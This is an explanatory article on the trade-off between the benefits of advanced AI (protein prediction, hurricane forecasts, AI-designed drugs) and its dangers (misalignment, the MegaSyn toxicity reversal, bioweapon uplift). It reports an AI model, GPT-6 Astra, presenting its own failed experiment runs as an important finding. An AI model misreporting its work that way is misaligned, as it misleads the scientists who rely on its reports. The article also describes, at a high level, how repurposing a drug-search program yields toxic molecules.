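# The trade-off between the benefits and the dangers of advanced AI

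## What is the trade-off?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines able to learn, reason, plan and use language. Many researchers expect advanced AI to help with unsolved problems such as curing diseases, limiting climate change and supplying clean energy. Many also expect it to be dangerous, because a machine that can design medicines may also be able to design poisons, and because a machine far more capable than its makers might pursue goals they never intended. The trade-off is the question of how much danger people should accept to get the benefits, and whether they can get the benefits without the danger.

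Forgoing advanced AI is also dangerous. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) describes a choice between two risky paths. Without advanced AI, people keep dying of disease and old age and remain exposed to war and other catastrophes. Developing it creates new hazards but might also remove the old ones.

### The kinds of AI at issue

How much good or harm an AI system could do depends on what kind of system it is. A narrow system handles only one kind of task, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. A general agent takes on many kinds of task and carries them out over many steps with little supervision. Given a one-line request for a website, for example, it can write the code, test it and fix its own mistakes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the mental work that people can do, so a single system could both argue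 a lawsuit and plan a chemistry experiment. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, including physics, engineering and diplomacy. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2024) sensibly limits such definitions to tasks where "better" has a reasonably clear meaning and where people are not already close to the best possible performance, as they are in noughts and crosses.

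Essentially every AI system in use was narrow when Bostrom surveyed the field in *Superintelligence* (2014). In late 2026, the strongest systems work as general agents that often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The strongest systems still have uneven abilities, and the methods for making them do what their developers intend remain imperfect.

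In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) assume that superintelligence will arrive and do not try to prove it. They describe cheap machines that could replace almost all human labour, including scientific research, and could raise economic growth by several orders of magnitude. They expect advances in medicine, energy and transport to follow, but they also think the risk of destruction, up to human extinction, may not be very small.

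### The argument in four steps

The reasoning that ties the benefits to the dangers runs as follows.

1. Many global problems persist partly because people lack the knowledge or the capacity to solve them. (Empirical.)
2. More intelligence supplies both knowledge and capacity. (Empirical.)
3. Intelligence serves whatever goal a system receives or acquires. (Conceptual.)
4. So the systems most able to help are also the systems most able to harm. (Conceptual, as an inference from steps 2 and 3.)

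Tuberculosis illustrates both the appeal of step 1 and its weakness. A tenth-century peasant could not have invented a cure for it, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, remarks in his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Doctors have long had a cure, yet the disease still kills more than a million people a year, mostly in places short of money and clinics. A critic can therefore argue that the worst problems persist because of poverty, conflict and lack of political will, which no discovery removes. Because step 1 includes the word "partly", this objection doesn't refute it outright, but the smaller the part ignorance plays, the less AI can contribute.

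The claim that intelligence supplies knowledge and capacity is bolder. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft of the same chapter, defended it by comparing humans with other species. He thought people tend to focus on the wrong gap, the one between Einstein and an ordinary person, and so reasonably object that clever people often lose to rich or well-armed ones. Humans began with no great advantage in claws, teeth or armour, he argued, yet they invented both guns and money. On a scale from an amoeba to a human being, he placed the whole range of human talent inside a small dot. He concluded that people underestimate both the good and the harm AI could do.

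Others object that scientific progress depends on more than intelligence. Nobody can deduce the facts of biology from first principles, so someone has to observe them, which can take years. Even a large number of AIs far smarter than Einstein might therefore help surprisingly little. Nielsen takes this objection seriously and expects superintelligence to remove many of today's bottlenecks but run into new ones. The objection changes the trade-off less than it may seem to, because whatever slows an AI's work on vaccines is likely to slow its work on weapons too, though perhaps not equally.

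Step 3 depends on what "intelligence" means. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the underlying idea the orthogonality thesis. It holds that, with some caveats, almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a philosophical commentary, points out that the thesis relies on defining intelligence as skill at means-end reasoning, or finding the actions that bring about a given result. By this definition, a brilliant reasoner can want anything. Someone who believes that true intelligence includes wisdom or moral insight will reject both the definition and the thesis.

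According to an argument in the online discussion of *General purpose intelligence*, that rejection commits the critic to the claim that there is some goal no efficient algorithm could pursue in the real world. A participant in the discussion raises a more modest difficulty, that some goals are too complicated for a simple agent to hold. To avoid it, the participant claims only that wherever an agent with a certain goal is possible, a much more intelligent agent with the same goal is possible too. This weaker claim is enough for step 3. Both versions concern which minds are possible, so neither gives a probability that engineers will build a dangerous system.

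An AI system can end up with a harmful goal because a person gives it one or because its makers make mistakes. A system is misaligned when it pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. For example, a self-driving car told to reach the airport as quickly as possible might drive at 125 miles an hour. Solving misalignment would not stop people from deliberately giving AI harmful goals. Nielsen points out that a superintelligence that obeyed a doomsday cult could do enormous damage, so he considers how much power AI confers a more basic issue than who controls it.

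Many people find it hard to believe that a highly intelligent machine could have inhuman goals. Yudkowsky suspected that this was due to a bias towards imagining other minds as humanlike. He cited a 1996 experiment in which the psychologists Barrett and Keil told subjects about a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth. When the subjects answered questions and retold what they had heard, they still gave the computer strongly humanlike traits. The experiment tested beliefs about a mind's limits, not its motives, so it supports his suspicion only indirectly.

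The conclusion in step 4 is a case of dual use, which means that the same knowledge or tool can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A familiar example is ammonium nitrate, which is used in both fertilizer and truck bombs. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi applies the term to superintelligence, writing that it helps with anything one wants to do and can create or destroy, either in human hands or on its own.

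Getting from "this system could help or harm" to "the most helpful systems are the most harmful ones" requires a further assumption, that ability carries over from one purpose to another. This is fairly safe to assume for a general agent, because skill at planning and programming is useful for almost anything. The assumption often fails for a narrow system. The best weather model, for example, would be of little use to most attackers. A critic can also accept that AI systems have the power to harm but deny that harm will follow, arguing that defenders will have AI too.

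### How the idea developed

The idea that useful and dangerous techniques come together is older than the debate about AI. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann, writing mainly about nuclear weapons and controlling the climate, concluded that it was "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". Ten years later I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, applied a similar idea to machines. He reasoned that a machine that surpassed every person at all intellectual work would also surpass them at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He called such a machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

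The founders of AI research mostly ignored that proviso. Their proposal for the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, which researchers regard as the start of the field, covered self-improving machines. But in his 2014 book, Bostrom reported finding almost no sign that they had considered what might go wrong.

In "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in the 2008 volume edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, Yudkowsky compared humanity to a person who never ages but can still die in an accident. Sooner or later, such a person would. To last another million years, humanity would have to reduce every lethal risk almost to zero. Human institutions have never shown that kind of competence, and they came close to nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Minds smarter than human ones might be competent enough. Yudkowsky therefore saw smarter-than-human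 intelligence as the way out of the dangerous period and also, probably, the most dangerous single risk within it.

Yudkowsky suspected that the real alternatives were to become smarter or to become extinct. He admitted that the logic had holes. The largest is that he considered a horizon of a million years, which shows that humanity would need greater competence eventually, but not whether it would need it in the next decade or century. His complaint about his own time has held up better. He wrote that AI researchers in 2007 did not regard safety as part of their problem at all, and he feared that they would perfect powerful techniques that nobody could use to build a safe system. One of his examples was the neural network, a program that learns from data in ways its users cannot readily inspect. Neural networks now underlie all the leading AI systems.

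Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought these ideas to a wide readership. He reported surveys of experts whose median estimate was a 50% chance that machines would match people in most professions by 2040, though he warned that the samples were small and perhaps unrepresentative. He expected a more polarised outcome than the experts did, and thought an extremely good or extremely bad result somewhat likelier than a balanced one. He also gave an example of existing technology both causing trouble and containing it. On 6 May 2010, simple trading programs selling to one another briefly wiped a trillion dollars off the US stock market, and an automatic stop then halted the fall faster than any person could have.

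By the next year, prominent figures, most of them from outside computer science, were warning in public that AI might threaten human survival. Two leading AI researchers, Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz, responded in 2015 with a short opinion article in Communications of the ACM, *Rise of Concerns About AI*. They began with the benefits, writing that wider use of existing AI could prevent many thousands of deaths from road accidents and medical errors. They doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen, because it contradicted what computer scientists understood about the limits of algorithms, and they noted that the field had made little progress towards general intelligence. But they also wrote that even a system that was not especially intelligent could be dangerous if it had access to weapons or financial markets without careful human oversight.

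Dietterich and Horvitz gave priority to more immediate problems: software bugs, cyberattacks, instructions that machines take too literally, muddled handovers between people and machines, and the effects of automation on jobs and wealth. They still wanted researchers to study the loss of control over AI, even if the risk was very small and distant, and to talk openly with the public about it. *Artificial intelligence is raising concerns*, Linn's account of their article for Microsoft Research, listed fear itself as another risk. Public worry has since risen and receded. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, dates its peak to 2023 and 2024 and writes that by 2025 and 2026 many political decisions were driven more by the opportunities of AI than by its risks.

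### Time, and whose interests count

People who agree about everything so far can still disagree about what to do, because they weigh different dangers over different periods. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. Examples are a pandemic that killed everyone and a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow.

A state risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in its present condition. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of asteroids: unless someone learns to deflect them, the chance that one strikes by 2030 is higher than the chance that one strikes by 2029. A transition risk, or step risk, is a danger that people face once, when they move from one condition to another. The standard example is the launch of a superintelligence. In Bostrom's 2026 paper, a patient with severe heart disease faces both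 kinds of risk. Each month without treatment adds to the danger, while surgery concentrates it in one day. Delaying the surgery or the launch prolongs every state risk, but it may give the surgeon or the engineer time to improve. Bostrom treats the launch as a single event for simplicity, though he concedes that superintelligence may arrive gradually.

How long a delay is worth accepting also depends on whose lives count. On the person-affecting view, what matters is how an outcome affects particular people, here those alive now, so a thirty-year wait for safer AI is a heavy loss if AI could have cured patients who die in the meantime. On the impersonal view, the lives of people who might exist in the future also count, so the same wait might be a small sacrifice for protecting every later generation. Bostrom and colleagues note that people who care greatly about their own survival, or their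 family's, have a special reason to want superintelligence soon enough to save them.

### Five responses

Some people want to hurry because they think that each year of delay means deaths that AI could have prevented and that, as Agar argues in *Don't worry about superintelligence*, fear of very improbable disasters should not hold back the expected benefits. Others, including Dietterich and Horvitz, would develop the technology with safeguards, testing and monitoring it while studying how it might escape control. A third group would build only some kinds of AI, such as narrow systems for medicine or energy, and leave out the general agents whose abilities transfer most easily to harmful uses. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares would not build advanced AI, at least for a very long time. Bostrom reports that they call for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind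 it and research into better algorithms. Still others deny that AI will be so powerful, because they think either that intelligence explosions are unlikely or that even the most intelligent investigator would learn about the world slowly.

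## How much has AI helped with global problems, and what limits it?

The amount of danger worth accepting from AI depends partly on how much it can help with disease, climate change and other global problems. By late 2026 it had made some useful work faster and more accurate. Biologists relied on it to predict the shapes of proteins, and forecasters to predict the paths of hurricanes. But the most advanced drug designed by AI for a target that AI had also found was still in trials, and most of the hoped-for energy savings were still projections.

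### Proteins and hurricanes

A protein is a long chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. Working out one shape in the laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold, a narrow system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the sequence of the chain. A 2020 contest compared its predictions with unpublished laboratory measurements, so no entrant could look up the answers. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reported a median error in the position of the protein's backbone of 0.96 ångströms, which is less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

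Google DeepMind put more than 200 million protein structures predicted by AlphaFold online for free, and by late 2025 the company counted over three million users. Two of AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It is much harder to tell how many patients AlphaFold has helped. A chemist who knows a protein's shape can see where a drug might attach, but still has to find out whether blocking that protein would help anyone.

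Biologists also use language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots. Abrishami found in *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools* that 17% of biology preprints (papers posted before peer review) acknowledge using them, almost as high as the share for specialised tools such as AlphaFold. An acknowledgement can cover anything from planning an experiment to correcting grammar, so the figure is a poor measure of how much the models contributed to the science.

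In weather forecasting, the benefit is easier to measure. Conventional programs solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture, while AI models learn patterns from decades of past weather. Google DeepMind's hurricane model, which the company described in Nature in August 2026, also learned from the records of thousands of storms. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. According to *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, November 2026), the DeepMind model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, and the centre ranks it among its best tools.

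In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), the meteorologist Michael Lowry compared the model with the centre's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30% at five days, and their strength about as well. Such evidence is hard to fake because the forecasts are made before anyone knows what the storms will do. However, the comparison covers only part of one season, and an extra day's notice helps most where people have roads, shelters and a reason to trust the warning.

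### Energy saved and energy used

AI forecasts also use less energy than conventional ones. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which put its own AI model into regular service in 2025, estimated that the model uses about a thousand times less energy per forecast than its conventional one. In 2016 DeepMind reported that its software had cut the energy used to cool Google's data centres by up to 40%. In 2023 Google and American Airlines reported on 70 test flights in which pilots used AI predictions to avoid air where condensation trails, which trap heat, would form. The pilots produced 54% less of these trails, though the flights that avoided such air burned about 2% more fuel. All these figures come from organisations with a stake in the technology.

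These savings are small beside the world's energy use, and AI itself consumes a lot of electricity. In *Energy and AI*, the International Energy Agency (2025) estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. It expected their use to more than double by 2030, to about 945 terawatt-hours, or slightly less than 3%. Data centres also run other services, such as email and video, but the agency named AI as the main reason for the growth.

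The agency also estimated that existing AI applications might avoid about 1,400 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035 if industry, transport and buildings widely adopted them. Generating electricity for all data centres produced about 180 million tonnes a year at the time of the report, and would produce about 500 million even in the agency's high-growth case. The potential savings are therefore much larger than the emissions. But companies are already building the machines that cause the emissions, and the savings depend on changes in how factories and power grids run and how people drive. The agency cautioned that nothing currently ensured such wide adoption, and that cheaper energy services could lead people to use more of them.

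### Drugs and antibiotics under test

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is the drug that best tests AI's promise in medicine. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs until breathing becomes difficult. About 5 million people have it, according to PUMCH's *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025), a notice from the Beijing hospital whose doctors led the drug's trial. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis. The approved drugs slow the disease but do not reverse it.

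AI contributed to rentosertib at two points (Insilico Medicine, 2026). One program combined genetic and other molecular data from scarred tissue with the scientific literature to rank proteins that might be driving the disease. It put TNIK, a protein few researchers had considered as a target for the disease, at the top of one of its lists. Another program then generated and refined molecules that might block TNIK. Many earlier AI projects had looked for better molecules against targets biologists already knew, so rentosertib also tests whether AI can discover something new about a disease.

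The 12-week phase 2a trial, published in Nature Medicine in 2025, enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites in China. Patients received either a placebo or one of three doses, assigned at random, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about equally common in all four groups. The investigators also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. On average, it rose by 98.4 millilitres in patients on the highest once-daily dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those on the placebo.

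That result is promising, but the trial was very small, with 71 patients in four groups, so each average comes from about 18 people. The 95% confidence interval ran from a gain of 10.9 millilitres to a gain of 185.9 for the highest dose, and from a loss of 116.1 to a gain of 75.6 for the placebo, so the two overlap a good deal. A trial this small and short can't establish that the drug works, although the hospital said in its notice that the study demonstrated both safety and efficacy.

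In July 2026 Insilico announced that rentosertib would enter a phase 3 trial, the large test that normally comes before approval. The trial will enrol 320 patients and treat each for 52 weeks, so it cannot finish before the second half of 2027. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said that rentosertib would be the first drug of its kind if it outperformed standard treatment and changed the course of the disease (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*). Because the trial compares the drug with a placebo, success would not by itself prove that rentosertib is better than existing drugs. Insilico acknowledged in *AI Meets IPF* that the whole field was still looking for its first big win.

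Another drug, zasocitinib, is further along, though it counts as "AI-designed" only on a looser definition. It is a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, and it succeeded in phase 3 trials that the drug company Takeda reported in December 2025. Its designers relied mainly on physics simulations of how molecules bind, with some help from machine learning, and they aimed at a target that biologists already understood. The drug's success is therefore good evidence that computers help chemists, but weaker evidence that AI can discover what causes a disease.

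*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found the same difference across many drugs. In phase 1, which mainly tests safety, between 80% and 90% of AI-discovered molecules succeeded, well above the usual rate for the industry. In phase 2, where a drug first has to show signs of working against the disease, about 40% succeeded, which is close to the usual rate. The sample was small, especially for phase 2. If the pattern holds, AI is good at designing molecules that behave well in the body, but not yet much better than people at choosing what those molecules should do.

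AI-found antibiotics are at an earlier stage. In *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery* (2020), Stokes and colleagues trained a neural network on 2,335 molecules that they had tested against the bacterium *E. coli*, then used it to search a library of about 6,000 drugs and drug candidates. Of the 99 highest-ranked molecules that they could test, 51 stopped the bacteria from growing. One of these, which they named halicin, was chemically unlike existing antibiotics and cured infections in mice. In 2025 the same laboratory, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used AI to design antibiotics from scratch, and two of them worked in mice.

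These are laboratory results, and many drugs that cure mice fail in people. Antibiotics also have a commercial problem that AI does not address. Doctors keep a good new antibiotic in reserve to prevent bacteria from becoming resistant to it. As a result, it sells poorly, and several companies that brought one to market have gone bankrupt.

### Returns to intelligence

The results so far come from narrow systems and early general ones, but the largest hopes are for systems that do not exist yet. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. Millions of copies would run at once, each 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks how much it could achieve in its first five to ten years.

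To answer, he borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, extra pilots add very little. Intelligence may work the same way, so Amodei proposes to ask of each problem how much being smarter would help, and how soon. He names five things that could hold intelligence back:

- Experiments take time. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and one experiment often has to wait for the result of another.
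- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- Laws, habits and governments restrict what people can do, sometimes for good reasons. Amodei counts nuclear power among the technologies that regulation or misplaced fear has held back.
- Physical laws set limits that nobody can remove, such as the speed of light.

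A simple formula illustrates the effect of such limits. Suppose scientific output, Y, depends equally on thinking, T, and experiments, E, and neither can easily replace the other. Economists might describe this with Y = 2TE/(T + E). When T and E are both 1, output is 1. If AI multiplies thinking by 10 and experiments stay the same, output rises only to about 1.8, and no amount of extra thinking can raise it to 2. If thinking could fully replace experiments, there would be no such ceiling.

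Amodei accepts that a ceiling like this exists at first, but he expects it to rise because AI can help build better instruments or find ways to learn from cells in a dish what once required live animals. In the formula, AI would increase E as well as T. He therefore rejects both the idea that superintelligence would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add almost nothing.

He forecasts that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He bases this on an estimate that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, accounts for more than half of the field's progress. The gene-editing technique CRISPR is one example. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, because the same few people tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. He also argues that scientists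 could have made many of them years earlier. They had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took about another 25 years to turn it into a tool. Many of the projects were also small and poorly funded, so a lack of money apparently didn't delay the discoveries.

The evidence for each of these arguments has another possible explanation. The same people may keep making discoveries because one success brings them better laboratories and students. A discovery can look overdue in hindsight even if nobody at the time could distinguish it from the many ideas that led nowhere. Missing data partly explains the CRISPR delay, since biologists worked out what the system does in bacteria only after they had sequenced enough viral genomes to compare. Amodei trained as a biologist and has a good sense of how research works, but he also runs a company that sells AI. He describes his predictions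 as guesses.

Some critics think Amodei's forecast is too cautious. They see no reason why AI should stay near the level of the best humans for a decade when it could help build more capable AI. Amodei expects this self-improvement but thinks it will matter less than people imagine, because intelligence has diminishing returns. The disagreement is hard to settle in advance, since the five to ten years in his forecast begin only when AI reaches the level of the best humans.

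Anthropic says its AI model, Claude, led the discovery of something similar to CRISPR. If the discovery holds up, it would be an early example of the kind Amodei has in mind. Hunt (2026) reported for CNN, in *Anthropic's announcement of a 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that Anthropic's announcement was controversial.

### How well present systems do research

Present systems are still some way from that country of geniuses. The research group Epoch AI tests them on its own work, such as planning research, analysing data and designing graphics. Its staff grade the results by hand against the standard they apply to employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the group gave six models 11 tasks in October 2026. The two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each met an average of 65% of the requirements.

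That does not mean the models could do 65% of the job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that the models may have met the easier requirements, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. For instance, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text for their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about what the models could do, which would have misled a scientist who relied on its report.

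Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that again none of the six met the standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. Two of the Claude models did as well as a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble telling which of their findings mattered. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

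Epoch found a similar weakness when it asked AI agents to invent a new method for training AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compared the agents' methods with one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human researchers' improvement, even though the agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments.

The tasks came from one small research group, so they don't represent all of science, and Epoch's second test compares AI with only one human method. The results still help explain why AI has solved famous problems in mathematics, where a proof is either right or wrong and requires no laboratory, but does worse when someone has to judge which question is worth asking or whether an experiment has gone wrong. Research on disease requires many such judgements.

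Any of these limits may be temporary. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI can complete real freelance projects, such as animations and architectural drawings, at least as well as a paid professional. When the index first appeared, the best system completed 2.5% of the projects to that standard. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that a later system, Fable 5, completed 15.8%, about twice the rate of the next best system. Epoch has also dropped making basic charts from its test because AI now usually gets them right on the first try.

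### A drug found in a day

Even if these weaknesses disappeared and an AI system could find a good drug candidate in a day, the drug would still need laboratory and human testing before doctors could prescribe it. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that candidates typically take seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process. Faster discovery shortens the stage before that, which Insilico says takes 2.5 to 4 years conventionally and 12 to 18 months on average in its own programs.

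| How the candidate is found | Time to find it | Testing and approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional methods | 2.5–4 years | 7–8 years | 9.5–12 years |
| Insilico's average | 1–1.5 years | 7–8 years | 8–9.5 years |
| AI, in one day | 1 day | 7–8 years | 7–8 years |
| AI, in one day, with testing in one year | 1 day | 1 year | About 1 year |

Even instant discovery would shorten the wait by only about a quarter to a third. Halving testing time would save about as much, without any improvement in AI.

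The table leaves out drug quality. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. If AI chose candidates well enough that one in three succeeded, the same number of trials would yield about three times as many medicines, even if each trial took as long as it does now. Better drugs could also shorten the trials. Amodei points out in his 2024 essay that trials are often large and slow because the drugs barely work. If a cancer drug adds a few months of life, doctors need many patients to tell its effect from chance. A drug that plainly cures people needs far fewer, and regulators already have faster routes for such drugs. He thinks the process could take about one year from start to finish, as in the last row.

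The COVID-19 vaccines come close to a real test of this example. In January 2020, Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised it that December, after a trial with about 30,000 volunteers. Nearly all of the wait was for testing and manufacture, which determined governments and companies cut to less than a year. But the design took only two days because scientists had spent decades on the underlying methods. The trial was quick partly because the virus was spreading so fast that many volunteers soon caught it. Governments had also paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccine would work, which they do for few diseases.

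Some delays in drug testing protect patients. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. The extra risk became apparent only after patients had taken the drug for about 18 months, so a one-year trial would probably have missed it. A drug against ageing would be even harder to test, because people age over decades.

Amodei wants regulators to prepare now for evidence from AI. They could decide in advance what would persuade them to accept computer predictions of a drug's toxicity in place of some animal tests. They could also accept simulated comparison groups, so that fewer patients receive a placebo. He warns that without such reforms, new drug candidates will overwhelm the regulatory system. His proposals would save time only if the predictions were accurate, and regulators can check that only by comparing them with real trials, which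 also takes time.

### When the shortage is not of ideas

A drug that passes every test still has to reach the people who need it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world about as slowly as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into useful products, and adopting those products, which happens only as fast as people and institutions can change. Factory owners needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers.

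They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, and they have evidence for this. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a program meant to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer had reported good accuracy, but researchers who independently checked it at one hospital system found that it missed about two-thirds of cases. After such failures, doctors have good reason to want proof before they trust the next program.

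AI is sometimes adopted quickly. The National Hurricane Center began using AI models within a few years of their invention, because it already had a system for sending out warnings and forecasters who compared models every day and could simply add new ones.

Measles is a harder case for optimists about AI because doctors already know how to prevent it. They have had a cheap and very effective vaccine since the 1960s, yet the World Health Organization estimated that measles killed about 95,000 people in 2024, mostly children under five. Two doses protect nearly everyone, but only 84% of the world's children received the first and 76% the second, and preventing outbreaks takes about 95%. The children who miss doses live mostly where there is war, where clinics are few or where nobody has paid for enough nurses and refrigerators. In richer countries, some parents refuse the vaccine.

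A lack of political agreement can limit progress on global problems as much as a lack of money. Engineers already know how to generate electricity without burning coal, and in many places this is the cheapest way to add new supply. But governments still disagree about how fast to close existing coal plants and who should pay for the change. An AI that designed a better solar panel would make an agreement easier to reach, but governments would still have to negotiate it.

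Amodei replies that intelligence also helps with delivery. Health workers eliminated smallpox in the 1970s and have nearly eliminated polio. Planning such campaigns is difficult mental work that AI might do better. A new invention can also make delivery simpler. People can catch malaria repeatedly and need treatment each time, so a vaccine that worked after a single dose would be far easier to distribute. Releasing mosquitoes that cannot carry the disease might require only a few central decisions. Mobile phones spread through sub-Saharan Africa without charity because people wanted them and could afford them.

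The history of smallpox supports him up to a point. The campaign succeeded partly because scientists had developed a freeze-dried vaccine that survived tropical heat and a simple forked needle that almost anyone could learn to use. A small skin patch that delivers the vaccine might similarly help with measles. In a trial in the Gambia, published in The Lancet in 2024, the patch produced about as strong an immune response as the injection, and health workers would need less training and refrigeration to use it. But guinea worm disease has almost disappeared without any vaccine or cure, because volunteers spent decades going village by village to teach people to filter their drinking water.

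Amodei is less confident about poverty than about biology. He notes that income per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and about $75,000 in the United States, and that corruption and weak institutions are human problems. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits of powerful AI could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years, given a huge effort by governments and charities. That would still save many lives. The optimists have the better argument for diseases that nobody can yet cure, such as pulmonary fibrosis or Alzheimer's, because money and goodwill cannot deliver a treatment that does not exist. The critics are more persuasive about measles, since countries could start saving children from it without waiting for better AI.

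## Why would an ability that does good also do harm?

An ability that helps people can hurt them in several ways. Someone can reverse an AI system's goal, so that a program built to avoid poisons searches for them instead. Attackers can use the same discoveries as defenders, as they constantly do with software flaws. An AI agent can also pursue a mistaken goal even if nobody intends harm. All three have already happened, though the search for poisons took place only on a computer and the agents pursued mistaken goals during tests.

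### A search for poisons

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, looks for new drugs with a program called MegaSyn. The program proposes molecules, scores them on how it predicts they would behave in the body, and uses the scores to propose better ones. Normally a molecule gains points for a useful effect and loses points for toxicity. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and colleagues (2022) reported that when they rewarded toxicity instead, the program produced 40,000 molecules in less than six hours. These included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons and many unfamiliar molecules that the program predicted would be poisonous. Urbina found it surreal how closely the exercise resembled the company's ordinary work, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make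 Chemical Weapons*.

The reversal was easy because the program already had to predict which molecules were poisonous in order to avoid them. Better predictions make the program's medicines safer, but they also make its list of molecules more dangerous if someone reverses the scoring. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of cancer drug design, describes the reversal as little more than a change of sign. The experiment showed how easily someone can redirect a search, but not how poisonous the results were, because nobody made or tested any of the molecules.

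In a reply titled *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons unreasonable because the world already has plenty of chemical weapons. History partly supports him. In 1995, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people on the Tokyo underground with sarin, a nerve agent that German chemists had discovered in the 1930s. The cult had trouble making and spreading the sarin, but it didn't need to invent a new poison. A new poison might still matter if it escaped controls that list only known ones.

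In an interview with Perrigo (2025), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Hassabis said much more broadly that inverting a system's goals would turn all of its good uses into harmful ones. This is true of programs that search for something, because they can be made to search for something harmful instead. It is less true of programs that only predict, since reversing the goal of a hurricane model, for example, would just produce bad forecasts.

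### What AI adds for a novice in the laboratory

To turn a list of molecules into a weapon, someone still has to make one of them. Researchers therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much better a person can do something with access to AI than with only their other tools. Most of this work concerns biology, where a successful attack could start a pandemic.

Trials with 2024 models found no significant uplift, according to the comparison of studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). But the next year, when Anthropic asked people to plan how they would acquire a biological weapon, those with its model Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those without it. By then, OpenAI's model o3 had also done better than 94% of virologists on laboratory troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR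 (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems.

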